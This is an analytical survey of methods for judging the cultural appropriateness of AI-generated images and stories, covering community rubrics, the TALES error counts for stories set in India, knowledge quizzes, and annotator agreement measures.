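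The vague concept was "cultural appropriateness", and the researchers left it to the participants to say what it meant. They recruited ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, eight people from Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India. Members of the research team who belonged to these communities chose two objects for each:

- For the blind and low-vision community, they chose a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
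- For Kerala, they chose the Kasavu sari, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.
- For Tamil Nadu, they chose the mridangam, a two-headed drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game in which players move shells or seeds between pits.

In online workshops, participants looked at generated images and real photographs of each object and said whether the public should see them as representing it, and why. Blind participants listened to written descriptions of the images, and each brought a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative, who could describe more. Everyone then listed the most important features of an appropriate image. The researchers separated the visible features that people mentioned from their reasons, and turned the features into yes-or-no criteria. For a guide cane, an image had to meet all seven of these:

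- The cane is not deformed.
- The handle is not curved.
- The cane is shaped like a stick about five feet long.
- The body has white sections.
- There is a tip at the bottom.
- It is not a wooden walking stick.
- It does not have the decorative stripes of a candy cane.

The researchers kept the reasons as headings. The first five criteria concern whether a blind person can use the cane, and the last two concern whether it could be confused with things that sighted people use. Participants in Kerala and Tamil Nadu also wanted each object to work as intended and to be distinguishable from related objects elsewhere. One participant said of the Kasavu sari that without the white and gold "it's just a saree".

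Some of what participants said was lost at this stage, before any automation. The researchers dropped criteria on which people strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this risks repeating the dominant view within a community. Some points of agreement also seem to have been lost. Johnson and colleagues report that blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards, partly because these emphasise tactile culture. They present this as an example of what participation adds, but an image with an ordinary typewriter-style keyboard also passes under their final rubric.

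To see whether the workshops were necessary, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu sari was much like the community's. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for "visual feedback", which is useless to a blind person, and the one for the mridangam left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. Johnson and colleagues suggest that evaluators could show a machine-written rubric to a few community members and organise full workshops only if those members find serious mistakes.

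When a researcher applied the community rubrics by hand to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority verdict more than 80% of the time. Johnson and colleagues point out that this is a weak test, because they had written the rubrics from those same verdicts. Participants had also disagreed with each other about a third of the images.

### What automation kept and lost

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The researcher who had led the work on each object's rubric applied it by hand, and GPT-4o applied the same rubric. The last column below shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

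| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Most of the images were bad, so rejecting all of them would also have produced high agreement. GPT-4o, with agreement of around 80%, did better than that only for the guide cane. Rejecting every image would be useless in practice because it would never identify a good one. GPT-4o identified 84% of the good guide cane images but only 22% of the good pallanguzhi board images.

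The results for single criteria are more helpful. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells and 43% on the shape of the racing boat's stern. Many of the criteria it handled badly were very important to participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at judging shapes, but they would not solve every problem. The mridangam rubric requires a body of jackwood and heads of goat, cow or buffalo skin, materials that even people find hard to identify from a picture.

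Automation did keep the rubrics' separate criteria, which give a developer more information than a single score would. When the researchers applied the mridangam rubric by hand, four of the five image models had left out the black disc in every image. The fifth, GPT Image-1, failed mainly because it added decorative patterns to the body. A developer would have to fix these faults in different ways.

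### Why share the authorship of a measure?

So far the case for involving communities has been practical, because they know things that researchers and models don't. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, add an argument about who has the right to decide. Their example is wellbeing, a thick concept because calling people well both describes their condition and approves of it. Measuring wellbeing therefore requires first judging what is good for people.

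They think researchers have three options. They can turn "wellbeing" into a technical term that means, say, a score on a life satisfaction survey. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it. Or they can settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect.

Alexandrova and Fabian argue for the political process when research is close to policy. Researchers who adopt a technical term avoid the value judgement but neglect their duty to anticipate how others will misuse the results. Researchers who make the judgement themselves claim an authority that they lack, because every definition of wellbeing is controversial and knowledge of it is spread across society. They may also coerce people. For example, if economists find that mental illness is the main cause of low life satisfaction, a government might make therapy a condition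 of unemployment benefits. Alexandrova and Fabian do accept a technical term in highly theoretical work, and they allow researchers to choose a definition themselves if the result would hold on any definition.

"Culturally appropriate" is also a thick concept, so the argument applies here as well, but the stakes are usually lower because people don't lose their benefits when a story describes the wrong sort of wedding. The argument is weak for a small academic comparison of models. It is stronger for a company that trains its model on the scores, because the company's definition of "appropriate" may then affect what millions of people read about Kerala.

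Alexandrova and Fabian's method, which they call coproduction, requires people with different kinds of expertise to share power over how a concept is defined and measured. They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know what "thriving" means for people in financial hardship. A survey of the charity's users drew 1,550 responses. A working group of users, staff and academics then held 23 interviews with one another and agreed on a theory of thriving. Twelve more people with experience of hardship helped revise it. The project paid these participants for their time and planned to credit them as co-authors. Staff contributed practical knowledge that the academics lacked, such as that a long questionnaire is too much for someone who urgently needs money. When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote their paper, the group had a definition and some possible questions, but no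 validated scale.

Neither of the image studies fully met this ideal of shared authorship. Qadri and colleagues named the five dimensions themselves, although they call for researchers to develop measures with communities. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation, and the researchers decided which criteria to drop.

### What local measures cost

Measures are hard to compare when each community writes its own. Fabian and colleagues (2022), who defend local participation in wellbeing policy, concede that standard metrics are easier to compare and add up, and that local ones may be idiosyncratic and may change as a culture changes. In one project, Indigenous participants included the quality of recent fishing at local water holes as a measure, which would mean little in a city.

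The rubrics from southern India have the same problem. No image of the Chundan Vallam passed, while 12% of those of the Kasavu sari did. Part of the difference may come from the length of the rubrics, since an image of the boat has to meet ten criteria and an image of the sari only five, and failing any one fails the image. The lower pass rate may therefore not mean that image models are worse at depicting Kerala's boats than its saris.

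Fabian and colleagues reply that standard measures are often less comparable than they seem, because people may use the same scale differently. They cite a study in which Americans and Danes reported different levels of satisfaction with their finances. The difference disappeared once the researchers used descriptions of imaginary people to adjust the answers to a common standard. Standard measures of diversity in images may have a similar flaw. A woman from Kashmir told Qadri and colleagues that images of women in hijabs might count as diverse elsewhere, but that in Kashmir they show the majority. She also wanted to see non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs. The same count of hijabs could therefore indicate diversity in one place but not in another.

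This reply shows that standard measures have faults, but it doesn't show that local ones are comparable. The anchored survey suggests that researchers can sometimes repair a standard measure. A better answer is that evaluators often don't need to compare cultures. A developer choosing between two models can test both with the same mridangam rubric, and the comparison is fair however local the rubric is. For comparisons between communities, What Works Wellbeing's *Discussing co-production in wellbeing policy and practice* (2022) summarises a proposal by Fabian and Alexandrova to start small, generalise with experience and use some common definitions and measures. The shared concerns about whether an object works and whether people can recognise it could be a starting point. Alexandrova and Fabian also accept that coproduction may not suit national or international statistics.

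A more recent objection is that a measure that fits a community's values may never become a sound quantity. Ohnesorge, in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, draws his evidence from the history of earthquake measurement. Scientists once ranked earthquakes on intensity scales, often designed with help from people in earthquake-prone regions. The ten levels of the Rossi-Forel scale depended partly on effects that residents could observe, such as "general panic". But nobody could show that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from VI to VIII. In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale based on instrument readings, and a later scale tracked the physical mechanism at the earthquake's source. These scales let seismologists compare earthquakes anywhere in the world, but a single number for each earthquake was of little use to residents who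 wanted to know how badly the ground would shake in their own town.

Ohnesorge infers that successful measurement often requires scientists to redefine a concept in ways that no longer serve the people who cared about it. He says that Alexandrova and Fabian have given no example of a sound quantity that stakeholders' values helped to shape. His own evidence is a single case from physical science, so it doesn't show how often the conflict arises. His argument is still a good reason to interpret rubric scores cautiously. For example, the researchers passed 40% of the cane images and 8% of the notetaker images, but this doesn't mean the cane images were five times as appropriate.

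An evaluator can accept this and keep the rubric. The percentages are still a sound measure of how many images met a written standard, and the list of failed criteria is useful without any scale of appropriateness. Ohnesorge's history supports this modest use, because the old intensity maps helped people locate faults and dangerous areas even though the levels were not true quantities, and seismologists have since revived them for that purpose.

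## Marking and counting errors in generated stories

A story set in Kerala has to get too many things right for a rubric to list them all, unlike a picture of a mridangam. Evaluators of stories therefore more often ask insiders to mark whatever seems wrong, then sort and count the marks. In *TALES*, Bhagat and colleagues did this for 540 stories set across India. They report that 88% of the stories misrepresent the culture they portray, though this figure depends on what they counted as a misrepresentation.

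### Seven categories

To find categories, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 24 people from an academic institution in India. Nine met in groups of three, each group from neighbouring regions. They read English stories set in places they knew and discussed them for an hour. The other 15 participants marked up stories individually. GPT-4 wrote all the stories, which were about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life. The researchers gave the comments 18 labels and merged these into seven categories.

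| Category | In the story | The participant's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka | Serving meat there would violate religious customs |
| Unlikely scenario | A character in Bangalore strolls in Cubbon Park after work | The character lives far away, and commutes in Bangalore are long |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" | Many people there prefer tea |
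| Oversimplification | The narrator calls the decorative art at a Kolkata wedding "rangoli" | The specific term is "alpana" |
| Factual error | A character visits a market called "Guntur Uppala Kambam" | Guntur has no such market |
| Linguistic error | A character studies at "Ferguson College" in Pune | The name is Fergusson College |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple in Kerala is "Father Thomas" | A priest with that name belongs in a church |

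These categories overlap. One story uses "Phuphaji" for an aunt, although it means the husband of a father's sister. Bhagat and colleagues list this as a linguistic error, but a reader has to know how families in northern India address each other to notice it. The errors participants marked as factual also need checking, since one participant said there is no desert at the edge of Jodhpur, although the city lies in the Thar Desert region.

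"Cliché" and "oversimplification" are thick concepts in Williams's sense. Someone who calls the filter coffee a cliché means that outsiders strongly associate it with South India and that the story is worse for including it. The association alone doesn't make it a fault, because plenty of South Indians do drink filter coffee in the morning. Similarly, someone who calls a word an oversimplification means that it is a general term used in place of a local one and that something is lost as a result. Using the general term isn't always a fault, since a guest from Gujarat might say "rangoli" at a wedding in Kolkata without anybody minding.

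Bhagat and colleagues told annotators in their guidelines that clichés, oversimplifications and unlikely scenarios are "not necessarily errors". But they counted all three as misrepresentations in their results, and the form had no separate question about whether they were faults. An annotator who noticed the coffee and liked it would have had the same difficulty that Nikhil had with "romanticised".

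Avoiding one of these faults can also lead a model into the other. A story that mentions only "coffee" may seem vague, but changing it to "filter coffee" may make the story read like a tourist brochure. Whether filter coffee is a cliché depends partly on how many other stories mention it, and an annotator who reads only a few can't easily tell. Repetition within a single story is easier to notice. One participant wondered why a story had "a very high focus on Jasmine".

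### What 108 annotators marked

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages, all native speakers of the Indian language they annotated in. The annotators had an hour of training and had to answer questions about the categories before they could start. Each read five stories set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language. They highlighted spans, chose a category for each and explained what was wrong. They then rated how relatable each story was, from 1 to 5.

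Six models wrote the stories: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 32B. The 12 prompts asked for about 1,000 words on subjects such as a visit to a local market, a wedding, or a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire.

The annotators marked 2,925 misrepresentations, or 5.42 per story. That is about one in every five sentences. The average rating for relatability was 3.25.

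Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of a million or more. The effect size was 0.21, which means that if one story of each kind is picked at random, the small-town story is 21 percentage points more likely to have more misrepresentations than to have fewer. The comparison did not control for the language of the stories, which could explain part of the difference. But cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most, which suggests that models contain less information about small places.

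The number of misrepresentations in a story only weakly predicted how relatable readers found it. The rank correlation was −0.27, where −1 would mean that more errors always went with a lower rating and 0 would mean no relationship. Using errors per sentence instead changed it only to −0.30. Part of this correlation may arise because the same person marked and rated each story, and a strict reader might both mark more errors and give lower ratings.

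One possible reason is that every mark had the same weight, so the misspelled college counted as much as the meat beside the Golden Temple. In *JuICE*, annotators also graded each error's severity as high, medium or low, so an evaluator could check whether readers mind the serious errors more.

### Errors of language and errors of culture

Misrepresentations were 56% more frequent in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil than in English (effect size 0.25). In nine languages with less text available for training, including Odia and Sindhi, they were about four times as frequent as in English (effect size 0.48). These differences don't necessarily mean that models know least about the cultures whose languages have the least text.

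However, linguistic errors increased most and made up most of the misrepresentations outside English. Cultural inaccuracies became less common, averaging 0.8 per story in English, 0.7 in the middle group of languages and 0.4 in the group with the least text.

This decrease doesn't mean that the models understood the cultures better in those languages, because the stories mentioned fewer local things that the models could get wrong. Bhagat and colleagues also counted culturally specific items, which are words or phrases that name something particular to a culture, such as a dish, a garment or a rite. The median story had 8 fewer of these in the middle group than in English, and 11 fewer in the last group.

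The 88% counts stories with an error in any of the seven categories, even a single misspelling. The abstract of the study's first version described these as stories with "cultural inaccuracies", which the revised version changes to "misrepresentations". The original wording can't be right if "cultural inaccuracies" means the category of that name. English stories average 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each, so at most about 80% of them can contain one, and the limit is about 40% for the languages with the least text. The true shares are probably lower, since some stories must contain several.

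An evaluator should therefore report cultural and linguistic errors separately. The annotators for JuICE had to label every error as one or the other. Cases like "Phuphaji" will still be hard to classify, but they should be far rarer than ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes.

### What to divide by

Bhagat and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find culturally specific items in the stories. They treated these items as a measure of how rich a story is, and calculated the share that each model misrepresented. The table lists the models from fewest to most misrepresentations per story.

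| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest misrepresentations per story, but it ranks fourth by the share of items misrepresented. Gemini made slightly more mistakes than Llama but mentioned nearly twice as many local things, and readers found its stories more relatable.

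Bhagat and colleagues' figures suggest that Llama's count of items per story is low because its stories are short. Llama and Gemini both averaged 2.1 items per sentence, the highest density of the six models. Dividing items per story by items per sentence gives roughly 22 sentences for a story by Llama and 41 for one by Gemini. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that Llama writes generic stories, but its low count is poor evidence of that. The count does show that an evaluator has to allow for length.

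Bland stories still have an advantage in a count of errors. Annotators should be able to mark some of them as oversimplified, but they have to highlight a phrase to do so, and they can't highlight a detail that is missing.

Dividing by the number of items has its own weakness, because a model can improve its score without correcting any errors. Suppose a story misrepresents 3 of its 40 items, or 7.5%. If the model adds 20 correct mentions of rice, tea and saris, the share falls to 5%. These additions are also likely to be clichés.

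A large number of cultural items doesn't make a story rich, either. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for each of 193 nationalities. They then removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell which nationality a story was for, which took only 9–17% of the vocabulary. The remaining text was more alike across nationalities than the original stories were, which suggests that the models were filling slots in a shared template. In an invented example from the paper, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice and Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice, and both go back to return extra change. All of Biren's items could be correct even though nothing in the plot depends on Bangalore. The models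 tested were old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer ones may vary their plots more.

Another option is to mark what fits as well as what doesn't. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to do this for 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, and to score each story from 0 to 100. The results for two communities, the Hausa of northern Nigeria and the Xichangana of Mozambique, show what a count of errors can miss.

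| Community | Unfitting spans per reading | Fitting spans per reading | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 2.4 | 14.0 | 57.4 |
| Xichangana | 2.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

An evaluator who looked only at the unfitting spans would have thought the two sets of stories about equally good. The scores also cover the pictures and come from different people, so the missing details may not explain the whole difference. The Xichangana readers also disliked Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. But participants in several communities treated a lack of local detail as a fault in itself, and one AmaXhosa reader called a text "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Ochieng and colleagues list this fault as "omission".

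### Whether the models knew better

Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked errors into quiz questions to test whether a model that gets a fact wrong in a story can still answer correctly when asked about it directly. One story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, and an annotator wrote that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial. The resulting question was "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi located in Manipur?" A language model drafted the questions, and 1,683 remained after 61 people checked them.

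On average, the six models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. The results were similar when each model answered only the questions based on its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 78% of these right in English and 72% in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the misrepresentations occur because the models fail to apply information they already have.

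Guessing accounts for only a little of this. In English, 43% of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% in the Indian languages. Suppose a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, and guesses correctly on a third of the multiple-choice questions and half of the true-or-false ones. It would need to know about 72% of the answers to score 77% in English, and about 54% to score 60% in the Indian languages.

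A bigger concern is that the questions contain hints. An annotator objected to a story that included pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, in an Odia wedding feast. The corresponding question names three dishes and asks which one is typically not served at wedding feasts. The wording reveals that one of them is out of place, so the model only has to pick the least festive. When it writes a story, it gets no hint that pakhala might not belong there.

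Clichés are even harder to turn into questions. In one story, a complex kolam, a floor drawing common in South India, "meant she was educated, artistic". The annotator thought it inappropriate to connect a woman's education with her kolam. In the resulting question, a model has to pick the cliché from two sentences, one saying that a kolam showed the woman's skill and the other that a complex kolam meant she was educated. It can choose the second because that is the more sweeping claim, without knowing anything about kolams. The question also has only one correct answer, though insiders could dispute the annotator's judgement and another reader might well call both sentences clichés, or neither.

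A question about the filter coffee could ask whether every South Indian household drinks it. A model would probably say no, but this wouldn't show that it had failed to apply its knowledge, since a character who drinks filter coffee is consistent with that answer. Answers to questions about clichés and oversimplifications should therefore not count as evidence for or against a lack of knowledge. The researchers' conclusion would be easier to assess if they had reported accuracy for each category.

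Later studies vary the format while keeping the content the same. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria and asked models to answer them both as multiple-choice questions and with explanations of two to four sentences. GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. The second figure comes from a sample of 59 questions. It also reflects a demanding standard, since a storyteller can correctly describe kola nuts being served without being able to explain the custom. Still, the difference is so large that a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence of knowledge.

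Newer models show a similar drop. *CultureForest* (2026) tests models on norms from 53 countries and regions, first with multiple-choice questions and then by asking whether each of the four options is appropriate.

| Model | Picks the right option | Judges all four options correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% |

Part of this drop occurs because all four judgments must be correct. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, will get all four right only 52% of the time. The models' actual knowledge therefore probably lies somewhere between what the two columns suggest.

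*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models fail to use what they know. It tested 18 open models on how ten cultures fill the same roles in their myths. The researchers trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the answer from a model's internal activity, and it was right 79% of the time. The models chose the right answer from ten options 67% of the time, but produced it in free text only 26% of the time. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the 79% doesn't prove that the models know the myths in the ordinary sense. The drop from 67% to 26% doesn't depend on the probe, though it may again arise partly because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

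An experiment can also test the explanation by adding a model's own cultural knowledge to its prompts. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracted such knowledge from a language model and included it in prompts for stories. Human readers then rated the stories as more culturally relevant, which would be hard to explain if the knowledge had been missing from the model altogether.

These results support Bhagat and colleagues on plain facts, such as the statue's location, but their quiz scores probably overstate what the models could recall without hints. Missing knowledge is also a larger part of the problem in Indian languages, where the models got 40% of the questions wrong even with hints.

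### One reader per story

The 108 annotators read five stories each, so each of the 540 stories appears to have had only one reader. A second reader would probably have marked other things. In the study by Ochieng and colleagues, only about a fifth of the unfitting text spans contained words that more than one reader had marked. Adding readers and keeping all their marks would therefore raise the average above 5.42, while requiring readers to agree, as JuICE did, would lower it.

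Having one reader per story makes comparisons between languages less reliable than comparisons between models. Only Odia speakers judged the Odia stories, so a difference between Odia and Hindi may partly reflect how strict the annotators were. Each annotator read stories by five of the six models, so differences in strictness affect comparisons between models less.

The instructions probably raised the count as well. Bhagat and colleagues asked for "any and all comments" about things that stood out and gave the filter coffee as an example of a cliché, which primed annotators to notice similar details.

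The prompts were short and named little more than a place and a situation. Bhagat and colleagues kept them short to see what the models would add by default, and they acknowledge that richer prompts might change the results. Some prompts also encouraged the faults that annotators marked. In one, the model had to write a story about a tourist who learns "unfamiliar traditions" from a local family, and in another it had to highlight a culture through its clothing, food and music. A writer from Rajasthan might also dress the schoolchildren in festival clothes if given the second prompt.

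The categories are based on comments from a narrow group of 24 people. Seventeen were men, their average age was about 24, and they read only English stories by GPT-4. Ochieng and colleagues developed a partly different list in Africa. It includes stereotyping and the violation of norms, which resemble categories from India, but also "substitution", in which a story includes details from the wrong community. For example, readers in three communities outside Zimbabwe independently objected to *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food. The list also includes "forced insertion", such as a single Kikuyu name that felt "thrown in".

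Companies have since replaced all six models in TALES with newer ones. The models in the African study, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, are no more recent than those in TALES. The 88% therefore applies to models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for models from late 2026.

### Hours and pay

Bhagat and colleagues paid each annotator 1,000 rupees for two hours of work, which allows 24 minutes per story of about 1,000 words. The marking took 216 hours and cost 108,000 rupees, or about $1,250 at 2025 exchange rates. These totals don't include the focus groups, the training, the people who checked the questions, or the researchers' time.

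For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), annotators in India and Nigeria earned $19.50 an hour for comparing stories, more than three times the rate for TALES. At the higher rate, the marking for TALES would have cost about $4,200.

Discussing the stories takes hours on top of marking them. Ochieng and colleagues gave their participants an hour of introduction, 20 practice stories and an hour to discuss the practice. Each participant then marked about 40 stories, and each community held three group discussions of about two hours. A participant who attended every session spent about eight hours in meetings.

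Comparing two models on 50 stories each, with two readers per story, would take about 80 hours of marking at the Indian study's pace. That would cost about $460 at the Indian study's pay rate and $1,560 at the higher rate.

Because of such costs, *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) tried a fully automatic method. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short texts in three Indian storytelling traditions, and a program measured how similar these were to authentic examples. Texts were less similar when the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali than when they were in English. For Bengali folk tales, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.39. But the authentic examples were English translations, and the program was trained mainly on English. The lower scores may therefore reflect the language of the texts rather than their fidelity to the tradition, which a Bengali reader could have judged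 directly.

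## What to do when insiders disagree

Two Bengali readers might judge the same folk tale differently. An evaluator who gets conflicting answers has to find out why they conflict before deciding what to do with them. Insiders disagree for at least four reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

| Reason for disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A tired reader skips a line | Ask the same reader again |
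| A gap in knowledge | A reader in Karachi has never heard of Nauroz and thinks the model invented it | Ask somebody who celebrates it, and let the readers talk |
| Different experience | One reader knows the huge crowds at Ganesh Chaturthi, a Hindu festival, in Mumbai, and another knows a quiet day at home in Bangalore | Record where each reader comes from, and narrow the claim |
| Different views of how the group ought to be shown | One reader wants clean streets in a story and another wants power lines | Ask for reasons, and report both views |

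Insiders may also disagree because of a problem with the text or the question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotators' disagreements, groups the causes into those related to the data, the task and the annotator. An evaluator should therefore check that the sentence has only one plausible meaning and that everyone understood the question the same way.

Annotators' mistakes can be hard to tell from real differences of opinion. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. One pattern of odd labels appeared mostly towards the end of each set, so the researchers attributed it to declining attention. They still found it difficult to distinguish errors from legitimate variation.

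When insiders disagree, having them rate the same texts again can help. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores did with their own old ones. Much of the original disagreement therefore did not reflect a settled difference of view. Some of the increase in agreement was to be expected, because the sample included texts on which the first scores had been unusually far apart.

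### The dispute in the Pakistan workshop

Participants in Qadri and colleagues' Pakistan workshop disagreed about how AI images should portray their country. One asked whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles, and argued that constantly flattering images would be inaccurate. Another worried that too much realism would restrict the AI's artistic capability. A third said that officials and ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats" and poles.

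Everyone involved knew that Pakistani cities have stray cats, so more information about the streets of Lahore would not settle the disagreement. Qadri and colleagues call such disagreements "ontological", meaning that people differ over what an image represents and what it should represent. The remark about ambassadors suggests that part of the dispute was about what the image was for, because an embassy poster and an illustration for a novel serve different purposes. An evaluator can state the purpose in her question and see how much disagreement remains.

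The participants also argued about clothes. Some thought that images of women in traditional dress made Pakistan look backward. One participant defended the images, saying, "You have to represent the culture as opposed to a small minority of women." A man replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one of the four could show "a woman from a modern society". An evaluator who guessed the first participant's opinion from that person's own clothes would have been wrong, because the same participant said that a woman in a crop top would look out of place in a bazaar, "even though that is very me".

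Suppose Qadri and colleagues had asked the participants to vote on each of the four images separately, and most had accepted traditional dress. All four images would have passed, and the results would not have shown the man's objection. He might even have voted for some of the images himself, because he objected to the set, and a form about single images has no place to record that. The vote would also have hidden a possible compromise. Three women in traditional clothes and one in Western clothes would give both participants most of what they asked for. An evaluator of stories can likewise ask readers about each of twenty stories set in Lahore and also about all twenty together.

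Qadri and colleagues write that the discussion shaped participants' goals and helped resolve some disagreements, but they report no ratings from before and after, so it is less clear how much it changed people's minds. Their transcripts do show participants learning facts from one another, as with Nauroz, and turning a general complaint into a specific proposal, such as one image in four.

### What an agreement score measures

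Researchers usually summarise disagreement as a number. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but raters who each flag only a few items will agree on most of the full set by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Second reader flags | Second reader doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reader doesn't flag | 10 | 70 | 80 |
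| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

1. They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 sentences, so the observed agreement is 0.80.
2. Each reader flags 20% of the sentences. If they did so at random, they would both flag 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of them and both pass 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The chance agreement is therefore 0.68.
3. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

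A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how often readers flag sentences. If each reader had flagged 50 sentences, with 40 in common, they would still have agreed on 80 sentences, but chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

The same effect appears in real data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement figures for 40 datasets. In an English hate-speech dataset, all the annotators agreed on 75% of the posts, but kappa was only 0.28, partly because just 9% of the posts were hateful. In a Kinyarwanda dataset with more evenly sized categories, all the annotators agreed on 80% of the posts and kappa was 0.79. Cultural errors are usually rare too, so an evaluator should publish the whole table along with kappa. The table above shows, for example, that both readers flagged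 only 10 of the 30 sentences that either flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above it is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible, though. It works with more than two readers and with readers who skipped some of the stories, and it can count "high" against "low" severity as a larger disagreement than "high" against "medium". But it needs at least two readers for some of the stories, so nobody could calculate it for the marks that Bhagat and colleagues collected.

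Higher agreement isn't always an improvement. In the work on unstated arguments, alpha rose from 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third, as the researchers refined the guidelines and limited the task to controversial content. The annotators had probably begun with different ideas of the task, and clearer instructions fixed that. For *DeliChess* (2026), a set of conversations about chess puzzles, trainee annotators' average kappa with the reference labels rose from 0.494 to 0.884, but only after they had seen those labels. The researchers warn that the second figure does not measure independent reliability. An evaluator could similarly get a high kappa by training Pakistani readers to accept only spotless streets, but those readers would then no longer tell her about the stray cats.

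A low agreement score may instead reflect a real difference within the culture. Suppose Javanese readers agree with each other about the scent of jasmine, and so do readers from Sulawesi, but the two groups differ. The overall score will be low even if everybody read carefully. The evaluator can check for this by calculating agreement within each group and between the groups. If readers also give the same answers a month later, careless mistakes are unlikely to explain the disagreement. If readers contradict both others in their group and their own earlier answers, the evaluator should suspect a problem with the question or the readers' attention.

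### Ways to combine or keep the marks

Suppose five Pakistani readers check a story set in Skardu in which Nauroz lasts one afternoon. Only the reader from Skardu, where the celebrations last ten days, flags this as an error.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No error |
| Keep only unanimous marks | No error |
| Keep each reader's marks separately | One reader in five flags it, and she is the only one from Skardu |
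| Discussion | She explains the custom, and the others can change their answers |

**Majority vote** works well against careless mistakes, because annotators rarely make them on the same item. But it fails when the minority knows more, and it needs a rule for ties. In several of the African hate speech datasets that Belay and colleagues used, four annotators could split evenly, and the compilers then chose "hate" because they judged missing hateful posts to be worse than mislabelling harmless ones.

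Belay and colleagues compared programs trained on majority labels with programs trained on annotators' separate labels. They grouped the annotators by how often they agreed. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and are averages that give every category equal weight.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | Best method using separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
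| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

These results support minority views less than they seem to, because Belay and colleagues scored every program by how well it predicted the majority's label. A program that learned from dissenters could therefore score well without ever giving their answer.

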